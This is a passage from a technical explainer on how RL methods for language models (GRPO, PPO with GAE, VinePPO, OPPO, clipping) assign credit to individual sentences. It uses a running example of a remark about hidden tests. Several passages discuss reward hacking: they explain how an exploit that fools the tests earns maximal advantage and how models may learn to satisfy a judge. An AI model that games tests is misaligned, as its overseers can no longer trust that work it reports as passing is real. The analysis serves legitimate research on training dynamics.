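$$w(q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

The division doesn't upset the cancellation that gives useless tokens an average push of zero. With a pass/fail reward, a token can affect its rollout's expected advantage only by changing the chance of a pass. If the pass-rate gap is zero, the average push is still zero. Otherwise, for a sentence with frequency $p$,

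$$\text{average push} = w(q)\, p(1-p)\,\big(V_{\text{with}} - V_{\text{without}}\big)$$

The factor is less extreme in small groups because all eight answers to a hard prompt often fail. Bay and Yearick derive the average update for any group size, and from their formula the exact factor is the average group standard deviation divided by $q(1-q)$.

| Pass rate on the prompt | Factor, very large groups | Factor, groups of eight | Unanimous groups of eight |
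|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.86 | 1% |
| 20% | 2.50 | 2.11 | 17% |
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.47 | 66% |
| 1% | 10.05 | 2.61 | 92% |

Pass rates of 80%, 95% and 99% give the same factors as 20%, 5% and 1%, so very easy prompts get extra weight too. On those prompts, the extra weight falls mainly on the rare failures. With groups of eight, the factor can't exceed $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.65, however hard the prompt is.

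In the running example, with a gap of 20 points and a frequency of 10%, REINFORCE's average push was 0.018. Suppose the overall pass rate on the prompt is 52%, the same as at the branch point. GRPO then roughly doubles the push, to 0.036 in very large groups and 0.033 in groups of eight. Suppose instead that the same sentence raises the pass rate from 1% to 21% on a much harder prompt. The gap is still 20 points and REINFORCE's push is still 0.018, but the overall pass rate is only 3%. GRPO's push is now 0.106 in very large groups and 0.046 in groups of eight. Compared with the first prompt, the harder one gets about three times the push in very large groups, but only about 40% more in groups of eight.

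Within a single update, though, the contrast is large. A sentence gets the largest weight when it appears in the only success on a hard prompt, where each of its tokens is weighted +2.65. In one of the seven failures, the same sentence's tokens are weighted only −0.38. The weight is the same whether or not the sentence helped produce the success.

This could matter a great deal for exploits. If the only way to pass a task is to fool the tests, every honest rollout fails, and the first exploit the model finds is likely to be the only success in its group. Every token leading up to it, including any remarks about the tests, then gets the largest positive weight possible in a group of eight.

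A group with one pass still gets less total weight than an evenly split one. Bay and Yearick prove that a group's total update is its standard deviation times the difference between the average gradient of the passes and that of the failures. The standard deviation is 0.33 for a group with one pass and 0.50 for a group with four. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, these weights would be 0.11 and 0.25, so the division narrows the relative gap. Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter that set its pass rate. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. A language model shares its parameters across prompts, so the simulation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

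Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that successes on hard prompts get too little weight. They look only at groups with both passes and failures. On a prompt with a 2% pass rate, a pass scores 0.98 above the expected reward, but in a mixed group of eight the mean is at least 0.125, so the pass gets an advantage of at most 0.875. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't fix this. The advantage would then be 7.0 using the true pass rate, but is at most 2.65 using the group's statistics. This doesn't contradict the unbiased average in REINFORCE, which also counts groups where every rollout passes or every rollout fails. But "pushed hardest" means relative to other rollouts in training, not relative to the weight a rollout would get if the pass rate were known exactly.

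### The process reward hidden in shared text

A *process reward model* scores the intermediate steps of a rollout as well as its result. GRPO with an outcome reward has no such model, but Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that GRPO's update is identical to one in which each step has its own reward.

The proof rests on text that several rollouts share. If $m$ rollouts in a group start with the same tokens, each token in that opening gets $m$ pushes. The prefix and the token are the same every time, so the pushes act in the same direction in parameter space and simply add up:

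$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} A_i = m \cdot \frac{\text{mean reward of the } m \text{ rollouts} - \text{mean reward of the group}}{\text{std of the group}}$$

Suppose four of eight rollouts pass, and three of the eight are identical up to the end of the sentence about empty input. Two of those three pass, so each token in the sentence gets advantages of $+1$, $+1$ and $-1$, which sum to $+1$. This is equivalent to an advantage of $+\tfrac{1}{3}$ in each of the three rollouts, which is the difference between their pass rate of two-thirds and the group's one-half, divided by the group's standard deviation of one-half. Once the three rollouts diverge, each token gets the advantage of its own rollout.

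The average reward of the rollouts that share a prefix estimates the prefix's expected value, though poorly when only two or three rollouts share it. The theorem therefore describes, within a single group, the same cancellation that produces REINFORCE's average credit. It rewrites the update without changing it, and its proof assumes one update per batch and equal weight on all tokens.

The step rewards can penalize tokens in the best rollout in a group. In Sullivan and Koller's example, three of six rollouts share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The shared opening averages 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so GRPO makes it less likely even though it led to the highest reward. Sullivan and Koller consider this a flaw, especially since the push is multiplied by three. Their modified version divides each token's push by the number of rollouts that share it,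 and it beat standard GRPO in 15 of 20 benchmark comparisons on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. However, a continuation that one rollout chose now counts as much as one that five chose, so the pushes on useless tokens no longer cancel on average.

Sullivan and Koller measured how much text rollouts share while training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems. All but 12 of 6,700 groups of six rollouts had overlap of the relevant kind, as did every group of 36. However, two rollouts can create an overlap by agreeing on just a word or two more than the rest, so the share of each rollout's tokens that lie in shared text is a better measure. That share rose sharply as the model's accuracy leveled off, which fits with other findings that a model's outputs become less varied during training.

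Long chains of thought diverge quickly even when most tokens are predictable. If two rollouts with the same prefix choose the same next token 99% of the time, the chance that they are still identical is 37% after 100 tokens and under 1% after 500. The hidden process reward therefore matters most near the start of a response, late in training, in large groups, and when sampling is less random. It also matters when a method creates shared prefixes on purpose. Shen and colleagues describe one such method, TreeRPO, which branches several continuations off each intermediate step.

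A sentence partway through the reasoning will seldom benefit. Even if all eight rollouts in a group reached the running example's branch point with identical text, there would be only a 19% chance that two or more of them would write the sentence. Most of the comparison between writing it and leaving it out has to build up over many groups.

### Testing whether advantages favor a style of reasoning

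In principle, one can measure which habits a set of advantages favors before training on them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* for a general style of reasoning that was not part of their reward.

Zhu and colleagues studied Qwen3 models, which have two modes. In think mode, the model writes a long chain of thought before answering. In no-think mode, the prompt contains an empty thinking block and the model responds directly. The researchers trained three sizes of the model with GRPO in no-think mode, rewarding only the final answer to mathematics problems. The largest model's accuracy (8 billion parameters) rose from 0.17 to 0.43 on 90 competition problems. Its responses also came to resemble think mode. They grew from an average of 2,700 tokens to 7,200, and words and phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" increased from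 1.3 to 13 per response. The researchers then identified the small part of the trained model's internal activations that best separated the two modes. Replacing it with the original model's values removed 75% of the accuracy gain.

To find out whether the training signal itself favored this style, they had the original 8-billion-parameter model answer 256 training questions 20 times each in no-think mode. They divided the responses into groups of five and computed the advantages. Dropping the unanimous groups left 2,990 of the 5,120 responses. They scored the style of each response by how much more probable its tokens were under the original model after a think-mode prompt than after a no-think prompt.

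The correct responses with the largest advantages had the most think-like style. In groups with one correct response, that response got an advantage of +1.79 and had a higher style score than a randomly chosen response 57.8% of the time. In groups with four correct responses, each got +0.45, and the figure was 40.5%. Much of this difference could come from the questions, because hard questions produce both fewer correct responses and more think-like ones. Comparing responses within a group controls for the question, and correct responses still scored higher than wrong ones, by 5.9 percentage points in groups with one correct response and by 1.6 to 2.5 points in the others.

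These differences are small, so the researchers also tested how the advantages would change the model. They attached a fresh set of trainable weights, took one optimizer step on the 2,990 responses, and measured how far the model's activations had moved on a fixed set of texts. On their scale, 0 is the original model in no-think mode and 1 is a shift as large as the difference between the modes.

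| Weights on the responses | Shift toward think mode |
|---|---|
| GRPO advantages | +0.0075 |
| Positive advantages only | +0.0072 |
| Negative advantages only | +0.0057 |
| Advantages shuffled within each group | −0.0022 |
| +1 for every response | +0.0006 |

In the two controls, training equally on everything the model wrote barely moved it, and shuffling the advantages moved it slightly away from think mode. The shift therefore depended on which responses got which advantages. For comparison, the full training run produced a shift of 0.56. The single step shows that training initially pushed the model toward think mode, but not that the push stayed the same throughout the run.

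Researchers could apply the same method to grader-directed sentences. They would sample groups of rollouts from a training checkpoint, mark those that contain such a sentence, and compare passes with failures within each group. In the running example, the sentence appears in 13.5% of passing rollouts and 6.3% of failing ones. With about 1,500 passing and 1,500 failing rollouts, as in Zhu and colleagues' data, that difference would be easy to detect because its sampling error would be roughly one percentage point.

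But this comparison alone can't show that the sentence helps, because rollouts on the same prompt can follow different plans. The useless remark from the earlier example would appear in 66% of passing rollouts and 13% of failing ones.

The gradient step is the better test. One could take a step with the real advantages, measure the probability of beginning a grader-directed sentence at a fixed set of prefixes, and repeat this with shuffled and uniform weights in place of the advantages. Fixing the prefixes excludes any increase that comes only from the model choosing sound plans more often. If the probability still rose more than in the controls, this would suggest that the advantages favor such sentences directly or that updates from other text raise their probability through the network's shared parameters. Comparing the pass rates of new continuations sampled from the same prefixes, with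 and without the sentence, would help distinguish these explanations.

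## How PPO's value model gives tokens different credit

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network to predict, at every token, how likely the rollout is to pass. If the prediction rises when the model begins a sentence, PPO can credit that sentence separately from the rest of the rollout, which REINFORCE and GRPO can't do. How well this works depends on the accuracy of the predictions and on a setting called $\lambda$.

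### Generalized advantage estimation

The second network is the *value model*, or *critic*. It usually starts as a copy of the language model or of a reward model, with an output layer that produces a single number. This number, $\hat V(s_t)$, estimates the prefix's expected value $V(s_t)$. In the simplest version, training reduces the squared difference between the critic's prediction at each token and the rollout's final reward. The average error is smallest when the prediction equals the pass rate from that prefix, so with enough data and capacity the critic would learn the true values.

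PPO converts the predictions into advantages by *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, tested on simulated walking robots. It starts from the change in the critic's prediction when the model adds token $t$:

$$\delta_t = \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

At the last token, the actual reward replaces the next prediction, so $\delta_T = R - \hat V(s_T)$. A token's advantage is its own change plus all the later ones, each weighted by another factor of $\lambda$ for every token of distance:

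$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The general formula also discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$, which language-model training usually sets to 1.

$\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how far back later changes in the critic's prediction carry credit. With $\lambda = 0$, a token gets credit only for the change it causes itself. With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel and leave $\hat A_t = R - \hat V(s_t)$, so every token has the same reward but its own baseline. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the advantages of two neighboring tokens then differ by exactly the change in the critic's prediction between them. PPO weights each token's gradient by its own advantage and limits how far one batch can move a token's probability.

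### The running example with a perfect critic

Suppose the critic's estimates equal the true pass rates in the running example. The estimate is 0.52 at the branch point and rises to 0.70 when the model begins the sentence about empty input. For simplicity, suppose it then stays at 0.70 until the last token, 100 tokens later. The table gives the advantage at the branch point in rollouts that include the sentence. The last column gives the same advantage for a critic that predicts 0.52 everywhere.

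| $\lambda$ | Rollout passes | Rollout fails | Average | Average with a flat critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.48 | −0.52 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| 0.95 | +0.182 | +0.176 | +0.18 | +0.001 |
| 0 | +0.18 | +0.18 | +0.18 | 0 |

With $\lambda = 1$, the branch point gets the same advantages as in REINFORCE. Later tokens get $R - 0.70$, which is $+0.30$ in the 70% of rollouts that pass and $-0.70$ in the 30% that fail, so their average advantage is zero.

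With $\lambda = 0$, the sentence gets an advantage of 0.18, even in rollouts that go on to fail, and any other opening gets −0.02. Tokens between the opening and the last token get exactly zero. Over 1,000 rollouts the total push on the logit is still 18, as with REINFORCE, but the standard deviation of one rollout's push falls from 0.147 to 0.048.

A common setting is $\lambda = 0.95$, which halves the weight on a later change about every 14 tokens. At a distance of 100 tokens, the weight is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, so almost none of the final result reaches the sentence directly. A perfect critic still credits the sentence correctly, because its prediction rises by the right amount there. With the flat critic, the sentence loses more than 99% of its credit.

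Schulman and colleagues show that an inaccurate critic can bias the gradient when $\lambda < 1$ but not when $\lambda = 1$. So with $\lambda = 1$ and a flat critic, a helpful sentence still becomes more common through averaging over rollouts, as in REINFORCE. But PPO singles out a grader-directed sentence within a rollout only if the critic has learned that the sentence predicts passing.

A critic can also learn to associate success with a sentence that doesn't help. The remark "That should cover what the tests look for" mostly follows sound plans, so rollouts with it pass 86% of the time. A critic that detected the remark but couldn't assess the plan would predict 0.55 before the remark and 0.86 after it. With $\lambda = 0$, the remark would get a credit of $+0.31$ every time. With $\lambda = 0.95$, it would keep most of that credit unless the critic's predictions became accurate within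 a few dozen tokens. With $\lambda = 1$, the error would cancel on average, because the prediction after the remark doesn't enter the remark's advantage.

### How accurate critics are on long reasoning

The most direct way to check a critic is to sample many continuations from a partial rollout and count how many pass. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) did this in *VinePPO* with 256 continuations per reasoning step, for a seven-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the sampled pass rate. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65%, while averages from a small number of separate continuations were correct 70 to 90% of the time. The critic was also less accurate on later reasoning steps. The researchers suggest this is because early steps resemble text it saw in training, while later ones are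 more varied.

Their second test is closer to what happens at a branch point. They sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than chance. Yet the critics in their experiments looked well trained by a standard measure, with predictions that explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards. A critic can score well on that measure just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones.

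Later work points the same way. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found that as training went on, the critic got better at distinguishing passing responses from failing ones, but its predictions varied less within each response. Sampled pass rates often jumped where the critic's line stayed nearly flat. They call this value flattening, and trace part of it to the loss. All the predictions in a response have the same target, the final reward $R$, so their average squared error splits into two parts:

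$$\text{average squared error} = (\text{mean prediction} - R)^2 + \text{variance of the predictions}$$

The variance term penalizes any variation within the response. With unlimited data, the true pass rates would still minimize the loss, so the penalty can only explain why a critic trained on limited data doesn't learn them. The second proposed cause is that neighboring prefixes are almost identical, so training on every token repeats nearly the same update many times.

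One proposed remedy is to train the critic at only three or four widely spaced positions in each response. This raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks from 37.6% to 45.6% for a four-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 50.5% for an eight-billion-parameter model. Using three randomly placed positions did slightly worse than ordinary PPO, so the spacing mattered.

Wang, Li and colleagues report the lowest figures, from a test of whether critics at least get the direction of a change in pass rate right. At each of five checkpoints, they sampled eight responses to each of 64 training prompts and estimated the pass rate at nine points along each response, using 128 continuations per point. The PPO critic's predictions moved in the same direction as the sampled pass rates 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, where guessing would give about 50%. In one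 response, the false claim that an equation had only one solution lowered the pass rate by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

Some of these errors must come from changes so small that even 128 continuations can't establish their direction. But in a separate comparison of critics on one fixed model, leaving out the noisier changes raised the standard critic's accuracy only from 50.5% to 51.2%. The researchers' new critic, which adds up a contribution from each token, reached 53.9%. This small improvement went along with a gain of 8.4 points in the trained model's average mathematics score. The new critic's advantages also had the right sign more often, by 15 to 20 points at the later checkpoints. With $\lambda = 1$, the sign depends on the level of each prediction as well as on its changes.

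A bad critic can harm training. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes runs in which responses quickly got shorter and accuracy fell. These runs followed the common practice of initializing the critic from a reward model. Reward models are trained to score finished responses and tend to give unfinished ones low scores, so the critic's estimates rose as the response went on, which gave early tokens undeserved positive advantages.

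The critic also had trouble learning from the final reward. When its training target uses $\lambda$ below 1, that reward reaches a token $n$ places earlier with a weight of only $\lambda^n$. Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on responses from a fixed model, then used $\lambda = 1$ for the critic and kept a lower $\lambda$ for the language model. The score on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, rose from 5.6 to 49.0. They argue that using separate values adds no bias to the language model's gradient, but their derivation removes only the baseline. With $\lambda$ below 1, the critic's later predictions still enter the advantage, so an inaccurate critic can still bias the gradient, as Schulman and colleagues warned.

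Even when a critic's value estimates do change during a response, they may change late. *SPPO* (2026) plots the estimates for ten randomly chosen problems, and those for correct and incorrect responses typically stay mixed together until the last few tokens. With $\lambda = 0.95$, such a critic would concentrate the credit around the final answer, and a remark about hidden tests written hundreds of tokens earlier would get almost none.

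Better training data may help the critic. *S3AC* (2026) trained its critic on responses from a later, stronger version of the model, because long correct responses were rare at the start. Among responses over 24,000 tokens, the original model got 5.0% right and the later one 61.8%. In one example, the critic's estimate rose when the response listed possible values that included the right one, and again when it settled on that value. In another, it rose when a computed number matched one of the multiple-choice options. In both examples, the critic detected an answer as the model reached it, which is easier than predicting that a remark will lead to better code later.

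With $\lambda = 1$, these errors do not change the average update, but Li, Yan and colleagues show that errors within a response still change the update from any finite batch. Almost all the measurements also come from mathematics. A critic might learn more easily that mentioning empty input helps if the same tests recur across thousands of coding tasks, but that would have to be measured.

### Estimating credit by sampling continuations

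VinePPO replaces the value model with sampling, a method researchers also use to check value models. It divides a response into reasoning steps and has the language model continue the text up to each step, nine times by default. The average reward of these continuations estimates the value at that point. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step gets that advantage.

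In the running example, if the sentence is its own step, its credit averages $+0.18$, with a standard error of about 0.23 for any one rollout. That is still noisy, but it is about half the standard deviation of the pass/fail result after the sentence, which is 0.46. A useless sentence gets zero credit on average, even when it appears mostly in rollouts that were going well. An exploit that passes the tests gets full credit, because the same grader scores the continuations.

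Sampling made each VinePPO training iteration up to twice as slow as PPO's for the seven-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in less total time on both because it assigned credit better. Sampling takes more computation as the reasoning gets longer, which explains the interest in substitutes that need less. According to Zhang, critics, judges and similar signals are only proxies for causal credit unless someone calibrates them against continuations or interventions.

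### Using a known answer to estimate credit

One substitute starts from Bayes' rule. The log-odds of passing, $\log \frac{V}{1-V}$, change at each token by

$$\log \frac{P(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix, rollout passes})}{P(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix, rollout fails})}$$

In the running example, the two probabilities for the sentence are 13.5% and 6.25%. Their ratio of 2.15 raises the value from 0.52 to 0.70.

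These two probabilities are unknown during training, so in OPPO, Li, Miao and colleagues estimate their ratio by showing the model the correct answer. One extra pass computes each token's probability with the answer in the prompt, which they divide by its ordinary probability. Adding up the logarithms of these ratios along the response gives a running estimate of the value, $V$. Each token's credit is approximately $V(1-V)$ times its log-ratio, so for the same log-ratio, credit is largest when the outcome is most uncertain.

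The ordinary probability stands in for the probability in failing rollouts, but it also includes passing ones. Even if showing the model the answer made it behave exactly as it does in passing rollouts, the ratio in the running example would be only $0.135/0.10 = 1.35$. The estimated value would rise to 0.59, giving a credit of $+0.07$ when the true credit is $+0.18$. Li, Miao and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is worst when the value is near one-half.

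OPPO would therefore favor the sentence about empty input if showing the model the right answer makes it more likely to write that sentence, which seems plausible when the answer is a function that handles empty input. A useful but generic reminder to check the work might get little credit, and a useless remark might get some if it sounds natural next to a correct answer. A sentence that leads to an exploit would probably get a low estimate, since an honest reference answer doesn't make it more likely. The verifier's result for the rollout still sets the sign of each token's advantage, so the estimates only change how much of the credit or blame each token gets.

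Reward redistribution also uses a known answer. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) splits the reasoning into segments and, after each one, measures the probability the model assigns to a reference answer and a reference solution. A segment's share of the reward depends on how much it raises those probabilities, so a segment that leaves them unchanged gets no credit, wherever it appears in the response. The method requires no new sampling.

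The method ignores continuations that don't match a reference, so it underestimates the value of other routes to a good solution. Ielanskyi and colleagues warn that the estimates could become meaningless when successful solutions are very different from each other, though they expect this to be rare in mathematics. Programs that pass the same tests can look quite different, so in the running example a helpful sentence could lose credit because it leads to a correct program that doesn't match the reference.

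### Judges, attention and position

*CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing language model to read each response and list the incorrect steps. In the paper's main example, every token gets 2 points if the final answer is correct, and tokens in a step that the model marks as wrong lose 1. The model checks whether each step is correct, without predicting whether it will help reach the right answer.

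A reasonable guess about hidden tests would presumably pass this check whether or not it raised the pass rate, so only the final result would distinguish a helpful guess from a useless one. If the judge always objected to the sentence, the penalty could outweigh the benefit. In the running example, the sentence's tokens would average $2 \times 0.7 - 1 = 0.4$ points, while unpenalized alternatives would average $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The sentence would become less common unless it raised the pass rate by more than 50 percentage points. This could suppress openly stated exploits, but a model can also learn to satisfy the judge. When Xie and colleagues made the penalty too large, responses filled with easy, correct steps while final-answer accuracy declined.

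Attention-flow weighting instead assigns credit using the model's attention weights. In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) treat these weights as links between tokens, keep the routes that lead from the prompt to the answer, and calculate how much flow passes through each token. The 40% of tokens with the most flow get more weight in training. To test whether flow matters, the researchers blocked attention to a fifth of the tokens in grade-school mathematics solutions. Blocking the highest-flow tokens changed 45.9% of answers, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for the lowest-flow ones.

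High-flow tokens were mostly punctuation, line breaks, variable names and mathematical operators, while nouns and verbs usually had low flow. A sentence such as "The hidden tests probably check empty input" might therefore get less weight than the symbols around it, even if it raised the pass rate. Flow measures influence on the answer, which can be good or bad, and the final result still determines the sign of the credit. Weighting tokens by flow can also disturb the cancellation for useless sentences. If the alternatives at a branch point have different weights, their pushes no longer balance when the rollout is already doing better or worse than its baseline.

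The method in Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, borrows PPO's $\lambda$ without its critic. GAE can be rewritten so that each change $\delta_t$ updates the current token and, with fading strength, the earlier ones. Reinforcement learning researchers call this fading record an *eligibility trace*. GRPO-λ uses the trace but replaces $\delta_t$ with GRPO's uniform advantage. In the first update on a batch, a token with $n$ tokens after it then gets the rollout's advantage multiplied by

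$$1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^n$$

With $\lambda = 0.99$, this factor is 1 for the last token and close to 100 for tokens far from the end. It depends only on a token's position, so a helpful sentence and a useless one at the same position get the same multiplier. Early in a long response, the multiplier makes the average push on the helpful sentence larger, while the average push on the useless one stays at about zero. Parthasarathi and colleagues report that another version of the method, which weights late tokens more heavily than early ones, also beat GRPO, so a rise in benchmark scores is weak evidence that a method has found the tokens that matter.

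## Sampling noise, clipping and rare sentences

Each training batch contains a limited number of rollouts, so a helpful sentence can become less likely by chance, and a useless one more likely. These chance effects average out only over enough rollouts. Most training methods also limit how far one batch can change a token's probability. This limit mainly affects rare tokens, and the first words of a grader-directed sentence are often rare.

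### How many rollouts it takes to detect a gap

In the running example, the model writes the sentence in 10% of rollouts from the branch point. With $N$ rollouts, an estimate of the pass-rate gap compares about $0.1N$ rollouts that contain the sentence with $0.9N$ that don't. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.1N} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.9N}} \approx \frac{1.54}{\sqrt{N}}$$

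After 64 rollouts, the standard error of the gap is 0.19, almost as large as the gap itself, which is 0.20. Only six or seven of the 64 contain the sentence, and there is about a 15% chance that the sentence will seem to lower the pass rate. The gap reaches twice its standard error after about 240 rollouts. After 1,000, the standard error is 0.05 and the gap is obvious.

The standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a gap one-tenth as large needs about a hundred times as much data. If the sentence raised the pass rate from 50% to only 52%, the gap would reach two standard errors after about 28,000 rollouts. Rarer sentences also need more rollouts. If the model wrote the sentence in 1% of rollouts instead of 10%, the gap of 0.20 would need about 2,100.

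The optimizer adds up the pushes without estimating the gap, but the same noise affects their total. The table shows the total push on the logit at the branch point, plus or minus one standard deviation, for a sentence with a frequency of 10% and a fixed model.

| Rollouts | Gap of 0.20 | Gap of 0.02 | No gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.2 ± 1.2 | 0.1 ± 1.2 | 0 ± 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 18 ± 4.6 | 1.8 ± 4.7 | 0 ± 4.7 |
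| 10,000 | 180 ± 15 | 18 ± 15 | 0 ± 15 |

Training runs sample far fewer than 1,000 rollouts from one prefix. The main run in *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, used 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts. Sixteen rollouts would contain the sentence once or twice. The whole batch of 8,192 is a much better sample, but only for a sentence that helps on many prompts. If the gap were 0.20 on all 512, its standard error over the batch would be 0.017. When a sentence helps on only one prompt, the credit it gets depends almost entirely on chance.

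### Lucky rollouts and drift

Suppose a useless remark about the tests appears in the only passing rollout of eight. GRPO gives the remark's tokens the maximum weight of +2.65. In other groups with a single pass, the remark is seven times as likely to appear in a failing rollout, where its tokens get a weight of −0.38, so the weights cancel on average.

The push on a useless sentence averages zero across rollouts, but the total behaves like a random walk, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of rollouts. The total credit for a sentence that affects the outcome grows in proportion to the number of rollouts, so it eventually becomes much larger than the noise. The useless sentence may still end up more or less common than it started, and the reward doesn't correct this drift.

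A sentence's probability can drift even when the pushes on its logit average to zero. A sentence with a frequency of 10% rises to 15.5% if its logit goes up by 0.5 and falls to 6.3% if it goes down by 0.5. The average is 10.9%, so equal and opposite pushes make a rare sentence slightly more common on average. The effect depends on the square of the step, so it is very small at the learning rates researchers use for language models.

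The effects of bad luck can last longer than those of good luck, because a sentence that has become rare seldom appears in a rollout and has few chances to recover. When a helpful sentence's frequency falls from 10% to 0.1%, the noise in one rollout's push falls to about a tenth of its earlier size, but the average credit falls to about a ninetieth. An unlucky start can therefore keep a helpful sentence rare for a long time.

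### Which tokens get large updates

Noise and credit both depend on how much a token's updates change the model. A sampled token's logit moves in proportion to $1 - \pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient at every layer of the network has lower and upper bounds proportional to the same factor.

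The researchers tested the consequences while training a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles with GRPO. When they updated the model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25, the probabilities of all tokens changed in much the same way as in a full update. Tokens with a probability above 0.75 even changed more in this update than in one that used only their own gradients. In a full update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 that had a positive advantage became more probable. For most words in a reasoning trace, other tokens' effects on the model's shared parameters thus mattered more than the word's own credit. The probabilities of the predictable later words in a grader-directed sentence would therefore mostly depend on updates from other tokens.

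*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) measures a different quantity and seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that REINFORCE updates likely tokens strongly and unlikely ones weakly. In the two-way choice from the running example, one sample of a 1% option moves its logit about twice as far as one sample of a 50% option. Converting these logit changes into probability changes multiplies them by $\pi(1-\pi)$, so the 1% option's probability moves about 13 times less than the 50% option's, and a rare opening can dominate the gradient yet stay rare.

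Another way to find the important tokens is to measure *entropy*, the model's uncertainty about the next token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured it at more than a million positions in Qwen3-8B's answers to competition problems. Entropy was below 0.01 at about half the positions and above 0.672 at only 20%. The most uncertain positions often held words that redirect the reasoning, such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", while the most certain ones held word endings and pieces of code or formulas.

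The researchers then trained models with DAPO on only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks from 66.6% to 70.7% for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 53.7% to 54.2% for an eight-billion-parameter one. Training the smaller model on the other 80% of tokens worked much worse.

The branch point in the running example would probably be in the high-entropy group. The 90% probability of "something else" covers many possible openings, and if it is spread over even a few of them, the entropy passes 0.672. With only one alternative, the entropy would be 0.33. Most of the words after the opening would fall in the low-entropy group.

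Yang, Luo and colleagues improved results by giving rare tokens less weight, but Wang, Yu and colleagues improved them by training only on uncertain positions, where rare tokens are common. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) traces the conflict to the number of updates per batch, which was 2 in the first study and 16 in the second. With few updates, rare tokens dominate the gradient and make it noisy. More updates move the model further from the version that wrote the rollouts. Because rare tokens' probabilities change by the largest ratios, clipping removes many of their updates, and likely tokens dominate the gradient instead. Measurements on a seven-billion-parameter model showed this reversal.

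Comparing models before and after training shows more directly what changed. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran a 32-billion-parameter base model and two trained versions of it over the same text. The next-token distribution barely changed at more than 83% of positions in the version trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% in the one trained with a more conservative recipe.

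While the base model was solving competition problems, the researchers replaced some of its tokens with the conservatively trained model's choices at positions where the two models disagreed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per response, or 3.9%, raised accuracy from 8% to the trained model's 25%. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern in other models and also tested whether training depends on rare tokens. Preventing a model from sampling the least likely 5% of the distribution during training substantially reduced its performance.

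Training mostly favored options that were already plausible under the base model. At positions with large changes, over 80% of the DAPO model's top choices were among the base model's top three, and only about 5% had started with a probability below 1%. A grader-directed opening that starts at 10% is therefore much more typical of the choices that training promotes than one that starts at 0.1%. However, these figures come from mathematics, and the 5% could still include an important new behavior.

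### The clipped probability ratio

In PPO and GRPO, clipping limits how far repeated updates on one batch can go. It uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the rollout:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The optimizer then maximizes the following quantity for each token, with $\varepsilon$ usually set to 0.2:

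$$\min\big(r_t A,\; \text{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8. A token with a positive advantage contributes to the gradient normally until its ratio passes 1.2, after which the expression is constant and its gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero for a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 0.8. Every ratio is 1 on the first update, so clipping has no effect until the second.

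The cap is relative, so it tightly limits rare tokens but has no effect on very common ones. *DAPO* points out that a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while the cap for a token at 90% is 108%, which no probability can reach. A token that gains the full 20% in every batch takes about 13 batches to rise from 1% to 10%, since $1.2^{13} \approx 10.7$.

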